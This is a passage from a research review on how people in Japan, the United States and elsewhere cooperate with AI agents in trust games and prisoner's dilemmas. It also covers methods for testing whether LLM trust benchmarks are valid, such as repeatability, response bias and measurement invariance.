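The prisoner's dilemma provides weaker evidence of a difference between countries. Neither player knew the other's choice, so their expectations mattered. In Japan, 48% expected a person to cooperate and 45% expected it of an AI agent, compared with 59% and 51% in the United States. Among players who expected cooperation, 71% of Americans cooperated with a person and 54% with an AI agent, compared with 73% and 70% in Japan. This difference between the countries was not statistically significant (P =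 .33). The evidence for a national difference therefore comes mostly from second players in the trust game, where the difference was significant (P = .006).

The paper's abstract overstates the result by describing algorithm exploitation as absent in Japan. The data support only the claim that it is weaker there than in the United States, at least in the trust game. The confidence interval for the Japanese second players is compatible with a cooperation rate of about 39% to 71% towards AI agents, compared with 66% towards people. Karpus and colleagues calculate that if exploitation in Japan were as large as their estimate for the two games combined, their study would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it.

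### How the agent chose its moves

The "AI agent" cooperated with a set probability and was not a language model reasoning about the game. The researchers first recorded how often people cooperated with each other in each game and role, then gave the agent the same probability. For example, 66% of Japanese second players cooperated with a person, so an agent in that role cooperated with a probability of 66%. Because the agent was as cooperative as a person on average, the different treatment it received must have come from what participants thought of it.

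The researchers also shaped those thoughts by telling participants that the AI was being developed to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are, and to be aware of the points both players could earn. Participants might have behaved differently without this description, and its effect could differ between the countries.

The agent's points benefited nobody, and the instructions didn't suggest otherwise. A second player who took 100 points from the agent cost no human any money, whereas a person would have been left with nothing. "Exploitation" is therefore a slightly loaded word for what the Americans did. The Japanese behaviour is harder to explain in purely material terms, because cooperating with the agent cost a second player 30 points, or ¥60, and benefited no one. Some participants may have imagined a person behind the machine, which Karpus and colleagues mention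 as a possible reason for the difference.

The comparison between countries has other weaknesses. The researchers collected the Japanese data between June and August 2021, after finishing the American study, so a change in attitudes towards AI between the two studies could look like a national difference. Both samples also predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and many more people have since talked to a machine that answers in fluent sentences.

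The paper uses "culture" to mean country of residence. The samples had largely similar demographics, and the difference between the two countries' second players remained after adjusting for age, gender, religiosity and knowledge of game theory. But participants in the two countries also read different languages and came from different economic and political circumstances. The study did not measure individual cultural orientation, which was unrelated to nationality in Buchan and colleagues' 2002 experiment. The results are therefore evidence of a difference between the two countries' samples, but the cause may not be cultural.

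### How people felt afterwards

After learning the outcome, participants rated six feelings from 0 to 6. The table shows the average ratings from those who had exploited an AI agent in either game.

| Feeling | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Anger | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Disappointment | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Happiness | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Victoriousness | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Relief | 4.5 | 5.1 |

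Japanese participants felt worse on all six, although they still felt much more happiness than guilt. They reported similar feelings whether they had exploited a person or an agent. Americans felt more guilt about exploiting a person (1.5) than about exploiting an agent (0.7).

Karpus and colleagues suggest that guilt may restrain people in Japan from exploiting machines. This is plausible, and selection among the participants strengthens their case. People who exploit an agent are probably less prone to guilt than those who cooperate. Fewer Japanese than American participants exploited the agent, so this selection should have made the Japanese exploiters report less guilt than the American ones, but they reported more.

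However, part of the difference may be unrelated to machines. Japanese participants also reported more anger and disappointment than Americans after exploiting a person. Adjusting for demographic differences weakened the evidence that the national gap in guilt was larger for agents than for people (from P = .03 to P = .07). Participants rated their feelings after the game, so the ratings can't establish that guilt influenced their choices.

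Findings about Japanese attitudes toward robots are mixed, so they don't establish whether people in Japan cooperate with AI agents more than people elsewhere do. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which more people in Japan than in the United States believed that robots can feel emotions, but also a review of 50 studies in which people in Japan and South Korea viewed robots less positively than people in several Western countries. Before collecting their data, the researchers expected to find algorithm exploitation in Japan too, possibly to a lesser degree.

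### A more humanlike chatbot

If people cooperate more with partners who seem human, making an AI agent seem more human might raise trust in it. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a chatbot based on GPT-4o.

In the first study, 1,100 people talked to the chatbot for about four minutes in their own language and then rated how humanlike it was. Two hundred were from the United States, and 100 each were from Germany, South Korea, Japan, India, Nigeria, Indonesia, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. The researchers had planned to include China, but participants there could not have accessed the model. Ratings averaged 3.98 out of 5 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, South Korea and Japan.

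The second study had 2,400 participants, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers made the chatbot's design more or less humanlike and its conversation more or less sociable, and each participant chatted with one of the four resulting versions. The more humanlike design had a human name, an informal tone and varying response times. The more sociable conversation was warmer and included more questions about the user.

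Participants then played the sender in a standard trust game, where they could send the chatbot up to 100 points. The researchers told participants that they did not know how the AI made decisions and that it was motivated to maximise its own points.

People rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points more humanlike than the least humanlike one and wrote it more messages, but they did not send it more points. Transfers differed by 0.002 standard deviations, and a further test ruled out an effect as large as 0.2 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 30 points, for example, an effect of that size would be 6 points.

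The questionnaire asked how much people trusted the AI system, whether they trusted its information to be correct, and whether they would trust it more than other people. Humanlike design did not raise reported trust in the whole sample either, but the answers differed by country. Brazilian participants reported more trust in more humanlike versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in the version with a humanlike design and an unsociable manner.

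Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the same design can raise trust in one country and lower it in another. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the design made no difference to transfers overall. The effects on trust that they single out in Brazil and Japan come from questionnaire answers, not from the points people sent. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study could reliably detect only fairly large national effects. It also estimated three effects on six outcomes in six countries, or 108 effects. About five of these would be significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere. The researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

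The manipulation may also have failed in some countries. According to the abstract, humanlike design reliably made the chatbot seem more human in every country, but the effect of the most humanlike version was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, not in Egypt, India or Japan. The coloured instructions in the 2002 experiment similarly made only some participants feel closer to their group. If a design doesn't make the chatbot seem more human to Japanese users, their response to it can't show how they treat a more humanlike agent.

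The two measures of trust also concern different things, since someone can rely on a chatbot's recipe but refuse to give it money because they don't expect it to be generous. The instructions increased this difference, because a participant who believed that the chatbot's only goal was to earn points had a good reason to send nothing, however friendly it had been. This may partly explain why the design had no effect on transfers. The experiment also had no human responders, so it can't show whether people in any of the six countries trust AI less than they trust each other.

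### Do people trust AI less than humans?

*Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison earlier in Britain. Its 2,905 participants played several games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the partner's decision. In the trust game, the sender had five units of money and could keep them all or send two, which became six. Participants sent the money in 62% of cases when ChatGPT would decide on the return and in 73% when a person would. (The published version, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), gives 74% for people.) The sample came from an online panel and was fairly representative of the United Kingdom in age, gender and education, so the result is a reference point for Britain, not for people in general.

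In this experiment, people trusted ChatGPT less than they trusted other people, and returned slightly less to it, even though it was acting for a real participant who received the money. When they didn't know whether ChatGPT or a person would decide, they behaved as they did towards people.

The 11-point gap in trust is hard to reconcile with Karpus and colleagues' finding that American first players trusted AI agents as often as people. The two experiments used different populations, agents and games, and their procedures may also have mattered. Dvorak and colleagues asked the same participants what they would do with a person and with ChatGPT, which may have encouraged them to distinguish between the two. Karpus and colleagues assigned each participant to only one kind of partner.

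A wider review suggests that people do not generally trust AI agents less than humans. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared human partners with artificial partners that performed equally well. People were less generous towards artificial agents, sharing less in dictator games, for example. But their willingness to take a risk on a partner or rely on it did not differ reliably between the two. The American trust game results fit this pattern, since first players took the risk and second players kept the money. However, the review's measure of trust includes more than trust games, and its average could hide differences between countries.

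### What a low score describes

An AI agent's cooperation score measures people's choices, so the same agent can receive very different scores in different countries, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is untrustworthy. In Karpus and colleagues' trust game, an agent that moved first trusted its partner in both Japan and the United States. Japanese participants then cooperated in 56% of cases and Americans in 34%. The agent's description and move were the same in both countries, so the agent can't have caused the difference.

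Labelling a player as an AI can lower that player's score even when the player is human. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had people in the United States bargain in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, and at least two players had to agree. The screen labelled each opponent as a human or an AI, but every player was human, and nobody could see their own label.

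In groups with both labels, players shown to others as "AI" earned about 18% less per round than those shown as "human". Proposers labelled "human" who faced one opponent of each kind initially offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners. The label caused the difference in earnings, so the result is not evidence about any actual AI.

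Telling people that a partner is an AI doesn't always change how much they cooperate. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a public goods game in which three people played with one computer program, labelled either human or AI. Players' cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on the label. They saw only the group's anonymous totals, which may have made it hard to hold a particular member responsible.

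People's beliefs about a machine can also be right in one game and wrong in another. Dvorak and colleagues found that ChatGPT often trusted others in the trust game but returned little, so participants who were reluctant to send it money were right. But in the prisoner's dilemma it always cooperated, and people still cooperated with it less than with a person (49% against 57%). Participants received no feedback between games, so they couldn't have learned either fact from playing. Their low trust therefore didn't measure how the agent actually behaved.

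The agent's design, including its appearance, description and past conduct, may also affect people's choices. A low score could therefore mean that a population feels few obligations to machines, that people misjudge what the machine will do, or that the design gives them reason to be careful. Researchers have to measure the agent's own trustworthiness by its choices as responder, such as the share it returns.

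An agent's willingness to trust also depends on its partner. In Karpus and colleagues' game, an agent that moves first can keep 30 points by stopping. If it trusts its partner, it receives either 70 points or nothing, so trusting earns more on average only when the partner's chance of cooperating is above 30/70, or about 43%. At the cooperation rates in the experiment, trusting would earn the agent an average of about 39 points with Japanese partners and 24 with Americans. An agent that knew these rates and wanted to maximize its points would therefore trust the Japanese participants and stop with the Americans, even though it followed the same rule with both.

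### AI as a distant partner

In Karpus and colleagues' study, American second players cooperated with anonymous people slightly more often than Japanese second players did, but with AI agents much less often. This pattern doesn't fit a model that treats AI agents only as very distant strangers, more socially remote than a stranger from another country. Under that model, populations that treat human strangers well should also treat AI agents comparatively well.

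People also don't seem to treat AI agents as they would a more distant human partner. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, Chinese students sent less to non-classmates than to classmates but returned a similar proportion to both. The Americans, by contrast, trusted AI agents as much as people but repaid the agents far less.

This makes more sense if closeness combines what a player expects from a partner with what she thinks she owes it. Let g again be the value that a player places on one of her partner's points, compared with one of her own. A second player who cooperates gets 70 points and values the partner's 70 at 70g. If she defects, she gets 100. She should therefore cooperate when

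70 + 70g > 100

or when g is above about 0.43. By this measure, 75% of the American second players valued a person's points highly enough to cooperate, but only 34% valued an agent's points that highly. In Japan the figures were 66% and 56%. The first player's choice depends much more on what she expects to get back. Americans could thus expect an agent to be as reliable as a person and still think that they owed it very little. (The calculation leaves out guilt and the wish to return a favour, which would have a similar effect on the second player's choice.)

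In the ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, Japan and the United States were both in the group of countries that rated agents as less humanlike. If people cooperated with machines because they found them humanlike, we would expect Japanese and American participants to treat them similarly. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different agents and took place about three years apart, but it counts against the simple explanation that Japanese people cooperate with machines because they see them as nearly human.

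People may also treat an AI agent differently depending on who benefits from its success. Karpus and colleagues expect people to treat an agent better when they feel close to the human who benefits, and they cite research in which people shared more with a computer whose earnings went to a person. But when Godazgar and colleagues described some "AI" players as acting on behalf of a human and others as acting independently, the gap in earnings was almost the same (£0.15 against £0.16 per round). The British participants trusted ChatGPT less even though it played for a real person.

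People may also hold machines to a different standard of conduct. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked people in the United Kingdom and the United States to judge how socially appropriate different choices were. Participants judged the same division of money less appropriate when a language model made it for someone than when a person made it. They also found it more acceptable to reject an offer from a model than from a person. People might therefore reject an agent's offer that they would accept from a stranger, and social distance alone doesn't explain that difference.

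People seem to place AI agents at different social distances depending on where they live, what they have heard about the agent and who gains from it. Some language models similarly treat humans as a separate group instead of as ordinary outsiders. The evidence that whole populations differ in how they place AI is still thin, since only one of these experiments compared human and AI partners in two countries. But it is enough to make "AI partner" a poor fixed point on a scale of social distance. An experiment that replaces a stranger with an AI agent may change several things at once, and those things may differ between Tokyo and New York.

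## How could a benchmark be tested for validity across populations?

Researchers could check whether a benchmark gives the same score on a second run and with equivalent prompts, whether different games give consistent results, whether the scores predict behaviour in realistic tasks, and whether a score means the same thing in every group compared. To compare how populations respond to social distance, they would also have to check that the change of partner worked equally well in each population. None of the studies described so far has done all of this for a trust game.

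How much validity evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes using a language model as a tool, describing its behaviour, using it to stand in for people, and using it to explain how people think. A researcher who has a model sort essays by topic mainly needs to show that it sorts them correctly. A researcher who calls a model trusting needs evidence that the word fits. Comparing the model's average score with that of Japanese students also requires measurement invariance.

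### Repeatability

The simplest check is to run the same prompt many times, each time in a new session. Lin suggests continuing until the average is precise enough, for example when its 95% confidence interval extends no more than 0.2 points either way on a five-point scale. In a $10 trust game, if an agent's transfers have a standard deviation of $2, it would take about 250 replies to estimate the average to within $0.25.

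Tests need repeated runs even at temperature zero, because a model can still answer the same request differently. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large open model gave 80 different replies to 1,000 identical requests at that setting. Developers may also update a model without announcing it, so researchers should record the version and date and repeat the test later.

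But 250 replies to one prompt give a precise score for that prompt only. If researchers write W versions of the prompt and collect R replies to each, the variance of the average is

(variance between versions) / W + (variance between replies) / (W × R)

Suppose the standard deviation is $1.50 between versions and $2 between replies to the same version. With 200 replies, the standard error is about $1.51 if they all come from a single version, but $0.36 if they are split evenly among 20 versions. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar result from an analysis by Žatuchin, in which asking 20 times instead of once raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

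### Equivalent prompts

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and varied the presentation. When they reworded the statements, most models were about as consistent as 150 Americans who answered both versions. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency much more. Qwen 2.5 7B then kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism one. These two results may not hold for larger models or for games.

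In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote many versions of seven economic tasks, including the trust game. The versions of each task differed in story and style but had the same payoffs. For each task, they used some versions to fit a simple rule that predicted a model's choices from the payoffs, then applied the rule to a version they had held back. They compared its accuracy with that of a rule fitted directly to the held-back version. If only the payoffs influenced the model, both rules should predict equally well.

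They often did not. Asking models to reason step by step helped on average, but not in every case. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did better than the others. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Dong and colleagues measure the discrepancy with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A distance of 0.2 means that on any criterion scored from 0 to 1, the two rules' average scores differ by at most 0.2. This bound is useful when an evaluator doesn't yet know which criterion will matter.

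Dong and colleagues' method requires researchers to decide in advance which features of a prompt are irrelevant. It treats "Participant 365", "Employee 47" and "Player A" as interchangeable names for a player. In a study of social distance, however, "Employee 47" could suggest a colleague, and a benchmark that counted every reaction to the name as an error would penalise a response it was supposed to measure. The list of irrelevant features may also have to differ between populations, since the word "osotua" mattered to Maasai players but might not matter to others.

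### Response bias

Stable answers can still be misleading if a model prefers high numbers or the first option. Psychologists detect this with reversed questions. Someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool", so agreeing with both suggests a habit of agreeing with everything.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe an answer as

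answer = m + k(trait − m) + bias + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale and k is +1 for an ordinary question and −1 for a reversed one. The trait pushes the two kinds of answer in opposite directions, and the bias pushes them in the same direction.

A trust game can have reversed questions as well. Researchers could ask an agent how much of its $10 it would send in half the prompts, and how much it would keep in the other half. An agent that says $8 both times has an estimated trait of 5 + ½(8 − 8) = $5 and an estimated bias of ½(8 + 8) − 5 = $3. Anyone who had only asked how much it would send would have called it very trusting. (People may also react to the word "keep", so human participants should answer both questions too.)

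Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory that 20,993 people had already answered. People's average answers to ordinary and reversed items were negatively correlated, as expected, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive, between +0.61 and +0.81. From these correlations, the researchers calculate that bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people, excluding random noise. These shares apply only to the personality inventory.

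They then added 24 measures of attitudes to risk, including both questionnaires and behavioural tasks such as choices between lotteries. Across all 29 instruments, the models' answers were less consistent the closer an instrument came to having equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of consistency, was between 0.85 and 0.96. These values, which psychologists would normally welcome, mostly reflected bias. A trust benchmark with 20 prompts all about how much the agent sends could look reliable for the same reason.

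Commercial models had an average bias of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for open models and 0.09 for the average person. Meyer and colleagues warn that using behavioural tasks doesn't avoid the problem, since their results were as bad for these tasks as for questionnaires. None of the tasks involved another player, so the bias may differ in size in trust games. It clearly still occurs, though, because in Bin Tareaf's benchmark, reversing two options changed one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

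Yes-or-no questions have a similar weakness. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models, including current ones, strongly favour either "yes" or "no". This could distort experiments like the one by González Bonorino and colleagues, in which the model answered yes or no to every possible offer.

Models also differ in ways other than their biases. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete or how moral a word is. On average, 16.9% of the variation came from how a particular model rated a particular word, separate from random noise and the model's general tendency to rate high or low. The share ranged from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender.

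Rating words differs greatly from trusting someone, but the same analysis would suit games. If many models played with the same set of partners at the same stakes, researchers could separate a general tendency to send a lot from a model's particular response to each partner, which is what a conditional profile describes.

### Agreement between games

A trust score should agree more closely with scores from other games that involve trust than with scores from games that don't, but the agreement needn't be perfect. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) repeats a classification by Mei and colleagues in which the trust game involves trust, fairness, altruism and reciprocity, while the public goods game involves free-riding, altruism and cooperation. A moderate correlation between scores in these two games could therefore reflect altruism alone.

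In Affonso's comparison of 25 models, the trust index and the cooperation rate showed a similar pattern across models. Bargaining demands stayed between 32% and 51% and did not depend on how cooperative a model was, which suggests that the cooperative models were not just giving in whenever they could. Attitude to risk doesn't seem to explain the differences in trust either, since 20 of the 25 models took almost no risks in the games that measured risk-taking, yet their trust scores varied widely.

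Models can score alike in two games for reasons that have little to do with trust. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, found a similar problem in tests of ability. Psychologists often use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden traits behind many scores. When researchers apply it to language models, the main "ability" they find largely reflects the model's size. Kearns instead treats size as one cause of ability and test results as imperfect measures of it. On results from a large public leaderboard, this method fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted scores on unseen tests better than a method based on size trends.

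For cooperation, the developer could be a confounder, like size. If one company trains its models to be helpful in every game, its models will score high on both trust and cooperation. The two scores will then correlate across companies even if they are unrelated within each company. Researchers could check this by comparing models from the same developer, but with 25 models from seven developers, they would have few such comparisons.

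Another option is to compare two measures from the same game. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) estimated how much money models expect a responder to return. GPT-4.1's expectations helped predict how much it returned when it was the responder. This is some evidence of a coherent pattern, though both measures were taken under the same rules and might share the same biases.

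### Behaviour in realistic tasks

Jung and colleagues also tested whether the questionnaires predict what models do. They had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white people who were moving house, and give advice on moral dilemmas. The questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as theory predicts. The correlation between sexism and racism, for instance, was 0.47. But their correlations with behaviour were only weakly positive or even negative. Models whose letters contained more sexist language tended to score lower on the sexism questionnaire.

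This is probably because developers train models to reject openly sexist statements, and a reference letter doesn't trigger that training. However, with 17 models, a correlation usually has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and even the 0.47 between sexism and racism falls just short. The researchers also measured sexism in the letters crudely, by counting words such as "warm". Still, their results don't justify using a questionnaire score to predict a model's behaviour.

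Games may predict behaviour better than statements do, because the answer in a game is at least a choice, but there is little evidence on this. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Kovač and colleagues, who found correlations below 0.3 between the values that models expressed and their behaviour in a donation task, but that again compares statements with choices. Trust benchmarks need a comparison between behaviour in a game and behaviour in a job. An agent could, for example, manage purchases in a simulated company, where a supplier sometimes pays back too much or delivers before being paid. Researchers would check whether agents with a high return ratio in the trust game also return more of the overpayments, and whether agents that favour insiders in the game also favour familiar suppliers.

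Niszczota and Antoniou mention that people give less in a dictator game when the rules also allow them to take money from the other player. Most real jobs offer more options than sending or keeping money, so a model that is generous in the game may be less generous when it has those options.

A weak correlation can also result from noisy scores. The correlation between two measures cannot on average exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the reliability is 0.4 for the difference between an agent's transfers to friends and strangers, and 0.8 for the measure of its behaviour at work, the limit is √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.57. Low reliability could therefore hide a real connection, but it can't explain a strong negative correlation.

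### Measurement invariance

Suppose a benchmark has passed all these tests in one population. Its scores might still mean something else in another. The usual way to describe this is

score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is what researchers want to measure, here trust in a partner. The loading is the change in the score when the trait rises by one unit, and the intercept is the score when the trait is zero. Measurement invariance requires the intercept and the loading to be the same in every group. In this invented example, three populations play a $10 trust game:

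| Population | Intercept | Loading | Sent when trust is 2 | Sent when trust is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 1.5 | $4 | $7 |
| B | $2 | 1.5 | $5 | $8 |
| C | $1 | 1.0 | $3 | $5 |

People in B send $1 more than equally trusting people in A, perhaps because they are more generous. Anyone who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that B is more trusting. Comparing changes would still work, because a fall in trust from 4 to 2 lowers the transfer by $3 in both populations.

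In C, the same fall in trust lowers the transfer by only $2. People there may find it improper to vary the amount much, whatever they think of their partner. Researchers who varied social distance would conclude that it affects trust less in C, even though the effect on trust is identical. Comparing how populations respond to social distance therefore requires equal loadings, and comparing their average trust also requires equal intercepts.

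The intercept also has to stay the same when the partner changes. It may change if senders are kinder to insiders, as they were in the Cameroonian villages, so researchers would need to run a dictator game with the same partners in each population.

Lin applies the requirement to comparisons between people and language models. Researchers should show that loadings and intercepts are equal in both groups before interpreting a difference in average scores. For answers in ordered categories, such as "disagree" and "agree", the thresholds (the trait levels at which respondents move from one answer to the next) have to match.

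Models and people seem to use answer scales differently. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compares simulated and real answers to questionnaires, and found that people chose the most extreme answers 27% of the time, while GPT-5.4 Mini did so 2.4% of the time. A model that avoids extremes may have a lower loading than people. The median language model also scored 0.21 human standard deviations above people on an index of the tendency to agree, which could raise the intercept of positively worded statements. Models may not avoid extreme transfers in the same way, since some of those described earlier chose the most cooperative option almost every time.

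A single trust game can't show why population B sends more than population A. B may be more trusting, or the game may have a higher intercept in B, meaning that B's members send more at the same level of trust. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need several measures of trust, such as transfers at different stakes, stated expectations and willingness to lend. If B scores higher on only one measure, that measure probably has a higher intercept in B. If B scores higher on all of them, more trust is the simpler explanation, unless the measures share a bias.

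They also need a sample of individuals, and Jung and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as an individual when the subject is a language model. Researchers could count each model as one person, but even 56 models, a large sample by current standards, is small for this kind of statistics. They could instead give a single model hundreds of personas, but the result may then depend on which personas they wrote.

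### Is strict invariance too demanding?

The argument for strictness is that if the intercepts differ, a gap between two averages could come entirely from the measure. Lin considers direct comparisons uninterpretable until researchers have demonstrated invariance, and says that similar questions or similar names for a trait are not enough. This requirement seems especially reasonable for comparisons with language models, because they arrive at their answers so differently from people.

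The argument against a strict rule requiring equal intercepts and loadings is that no two groups will ever have exactly the same ones. With a large enough sample, researchers will always find a difference, however trivial, so the rule would forbid nearly every international comparison. Many uses of a benchmark can also tolerate some error. For example, someone choosing the more cooperative of two agents needs the benchmark to rank them correctly, even if it misstates the size of the difference.

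Didenko and colleagues adopt a looser standard of this kind. They gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible options that reflect different cultural values, and varied the role and the topic. For 11 models, they also tried a second temperature and compared English with Russian. Absolute scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. They argue that a good benchmark should preserve that ranking and that researchers should always report the conditions along with the scores.

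A stable ranking of models is useful, but it doesn't show that the benchmark measures the right thing. Meyer and colleagues found that each model's response bias was fairly stable, especially within one type of instrument, and a stable bias also produces a stable ranking. Ranking models against each other also doesn't help compare them with people.

A more sensible question is how large a violation would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose an agent sends $7.00 and people in some population send $5.50. If other measures suggest that the intercepts differ by at most $0.50, the agent still sends at least $1.00 more than equally trusting people there would. If the agent sent only $0.30 more than people did, the difference in intercepts could explain the whole gap, and the comparison would be worthless. Reporting this margin lets readers judge the comparison for themselves, which they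 can't do from a pass or fail result.

### Equivalent manipulations

A benchmark can satisfy measurement invariance and still lead to the wrong conclusion about social distance, because an experimental manipulation can fail even when the measure is sound. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) distinguishes whether a score reflects the intended trait from whether an experimental change altered what the researchers meant to alter.

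Experimenters usually analyse such a comparison with the equation

score = b0 + b1 × distance + b2 × population + b3 × distance × population

Let distance be 0 for an insider and 1 for an outsider, and let population be 0 for A and 1 for B. Then b0 is what A sends to insiders, b1 is the change when A's partner is an outsider, b2 is the difference between what B and A send to insiders, and b3 is the difference between the two populations' responses to distance.

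Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A sends 60% to insiders and 40% to outsiders, while B sends 55% and 50%. Then b0 is 60, b1 is −20 and b2 is −5. B's transfer to outsiders is 60 − 20 − 5 + b3 = 50, so b3 is 15. Outsiders receive 20 percentage points less than insiders in A, but only 5 less in B.

It is tempting to call the 15 points a cultural difference. But the effect of a label on the amount sent is roughly a product:

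loading × change in trust per point of closeness × change in closeness

Only the change in trust per point of closeness describes how a population responds to social distance. If the loading differs between populations, the problem is in the measure. If the label changed closeness in A but hardly changed it in B, the manipulation failed in B, and b3 will differ from zero even if the two populations would respond identically to the same closeness.

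A manipulation check helps to tell these explanations apart. Participants rate how close they feel to the partner, say from 1 to 7. Here are two possible results for B:

| | Closeness to insider | Closeness to outsider | Difference in closeness | Difference in transfer | Transfer per point of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 20 points | 10 points |
| Population B, if the label was weak | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 5 points | 10 points |
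| Population B, if the label worked | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 5 points | 2.5 points |

If the label was weak in B, both populations send 10 points more for each extra point of closeness, and b3 differs because the label changed closeness less in B. If the label worked equally well in both populations, people in B respond less to the same closeness, at least in the money they send.

The calculation has several weaknesses. It assumes that the label affects transfers only through closeness, but people may also favour insiders because they expect favours back. A half-point difference in closeness is hard to measure precisely, and dividing by it can turn a small error into a large one. The closeness ratings also need measurement invariance, since a 5 in Seoul may not indicate the same closeness as a 5 in Madison. In the 2002 experiment by Buchan and colleagues, similarity ratings accounted for none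 of the label's effect on transfers.

A better design would adjust the manipulation before the main experiment. In pilot studies, researchers could try several kinds of group in each population and choose those that produce about the same difference in felt closeness, even if that means using coloured instructions in one country and shared classes in another. This would help with the conflicting Chinese results, where ten minutes of introductions and years of living together surely did not create equal closeness. But the procedures would then differ, so each would need its own checks for reputation, fear of punishment and other influences.

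Estimating b3 also takes far more participants than estimating an average. If individual transfers have a standard deviation of 30 points and each of the four combinations has n people, the standard error of b3 is 60/√n. Researchers would need about 1,130 people per combination, or about 4,500 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. The 2002 experiment had between 14 and 28 senders per country in each condition.

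Language models make it easy to run many participants, but the manipulation check is weak. Researchers can ask a model which group its partner belongs to, and a correct answer shows that it has processed the label. A rating of closeness is weaker evidence because it is only more generated text. Varying roles and topics, as Didenko and colleagues do, would at least show whether a label's effect holds across settings.

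### Two agents that change places

Even with a perfect measure and a perfect manipulation, the ranking of two agents can depend on the human standard. The numbers in this table are invented. They show the share of the endowment sent to three kinds of partner:

| Sender | Stranger | Member of a coloured-label group | Classmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 40% | 55% | 65% |
| Population B | 40% | 40% | 70% |
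| Agent P | 40% | 52% | 54% |
| Agent Q | 40% | 42% | 67% |

A benchmark that used only strangers would show no difference. With coloured labels, which agent is closer depends on the reference population. P is closer to population A, missing by 3 points to Q's 13, but Q is closer to population B, missing by 2 points to P's 12.

The ranking of P and Q also reverses if researchers keep population A but replace the coloured labels with classmates. P's error is then 11 points and Q's is 2. Averaging across the two kinds of group doesn't give a reliable ranking, because the average errors against A are 7 points for P and 7.5 for Q. A slightly different weighting would put Q ahead, and sampling error alone could determine the order.

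It is also unclear who an agent's classmates are. A model playing a student can have fictional classmates. An agent working for a real student could treat that student's classmates as close, but whether it should depends on its job rather than on the population it resembles.

### Ways to report the result

The same invented agents look quite different depending on how researchers report their results.

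| Report | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Single score: share sent to strangers | 40% | 40% |
| Conditional profile: extra for a label, extra for a classmate | 12 and 14 points | 2 and 27 points |
| Fixed standard: at most 5 extra points for an arbitrary label | Fails | Passes |

A single score is easy to understand and to track across model versions. It is usually compared with a single human figure. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, for example, compared 20 models with one human distribution, taken from Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis. Pooling experiments from many countries gives a stable average, but that average may not describe any actual population. A single score is good enough when an agent deals only with anonymous strangers under one set of rules, which is rare outside a laboratory.

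A conditional profile keeps differences that are lost in an average. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, argue for profiles over rankings more generally. They propose that each profile should state the field of use and the model version it applies to, and that evaluators should watch for changes over time. Their proposal is conceptual, and they work for a company in the field, but limiting a profile to one version is clearly right given how much cooperation has changed between generations of models.

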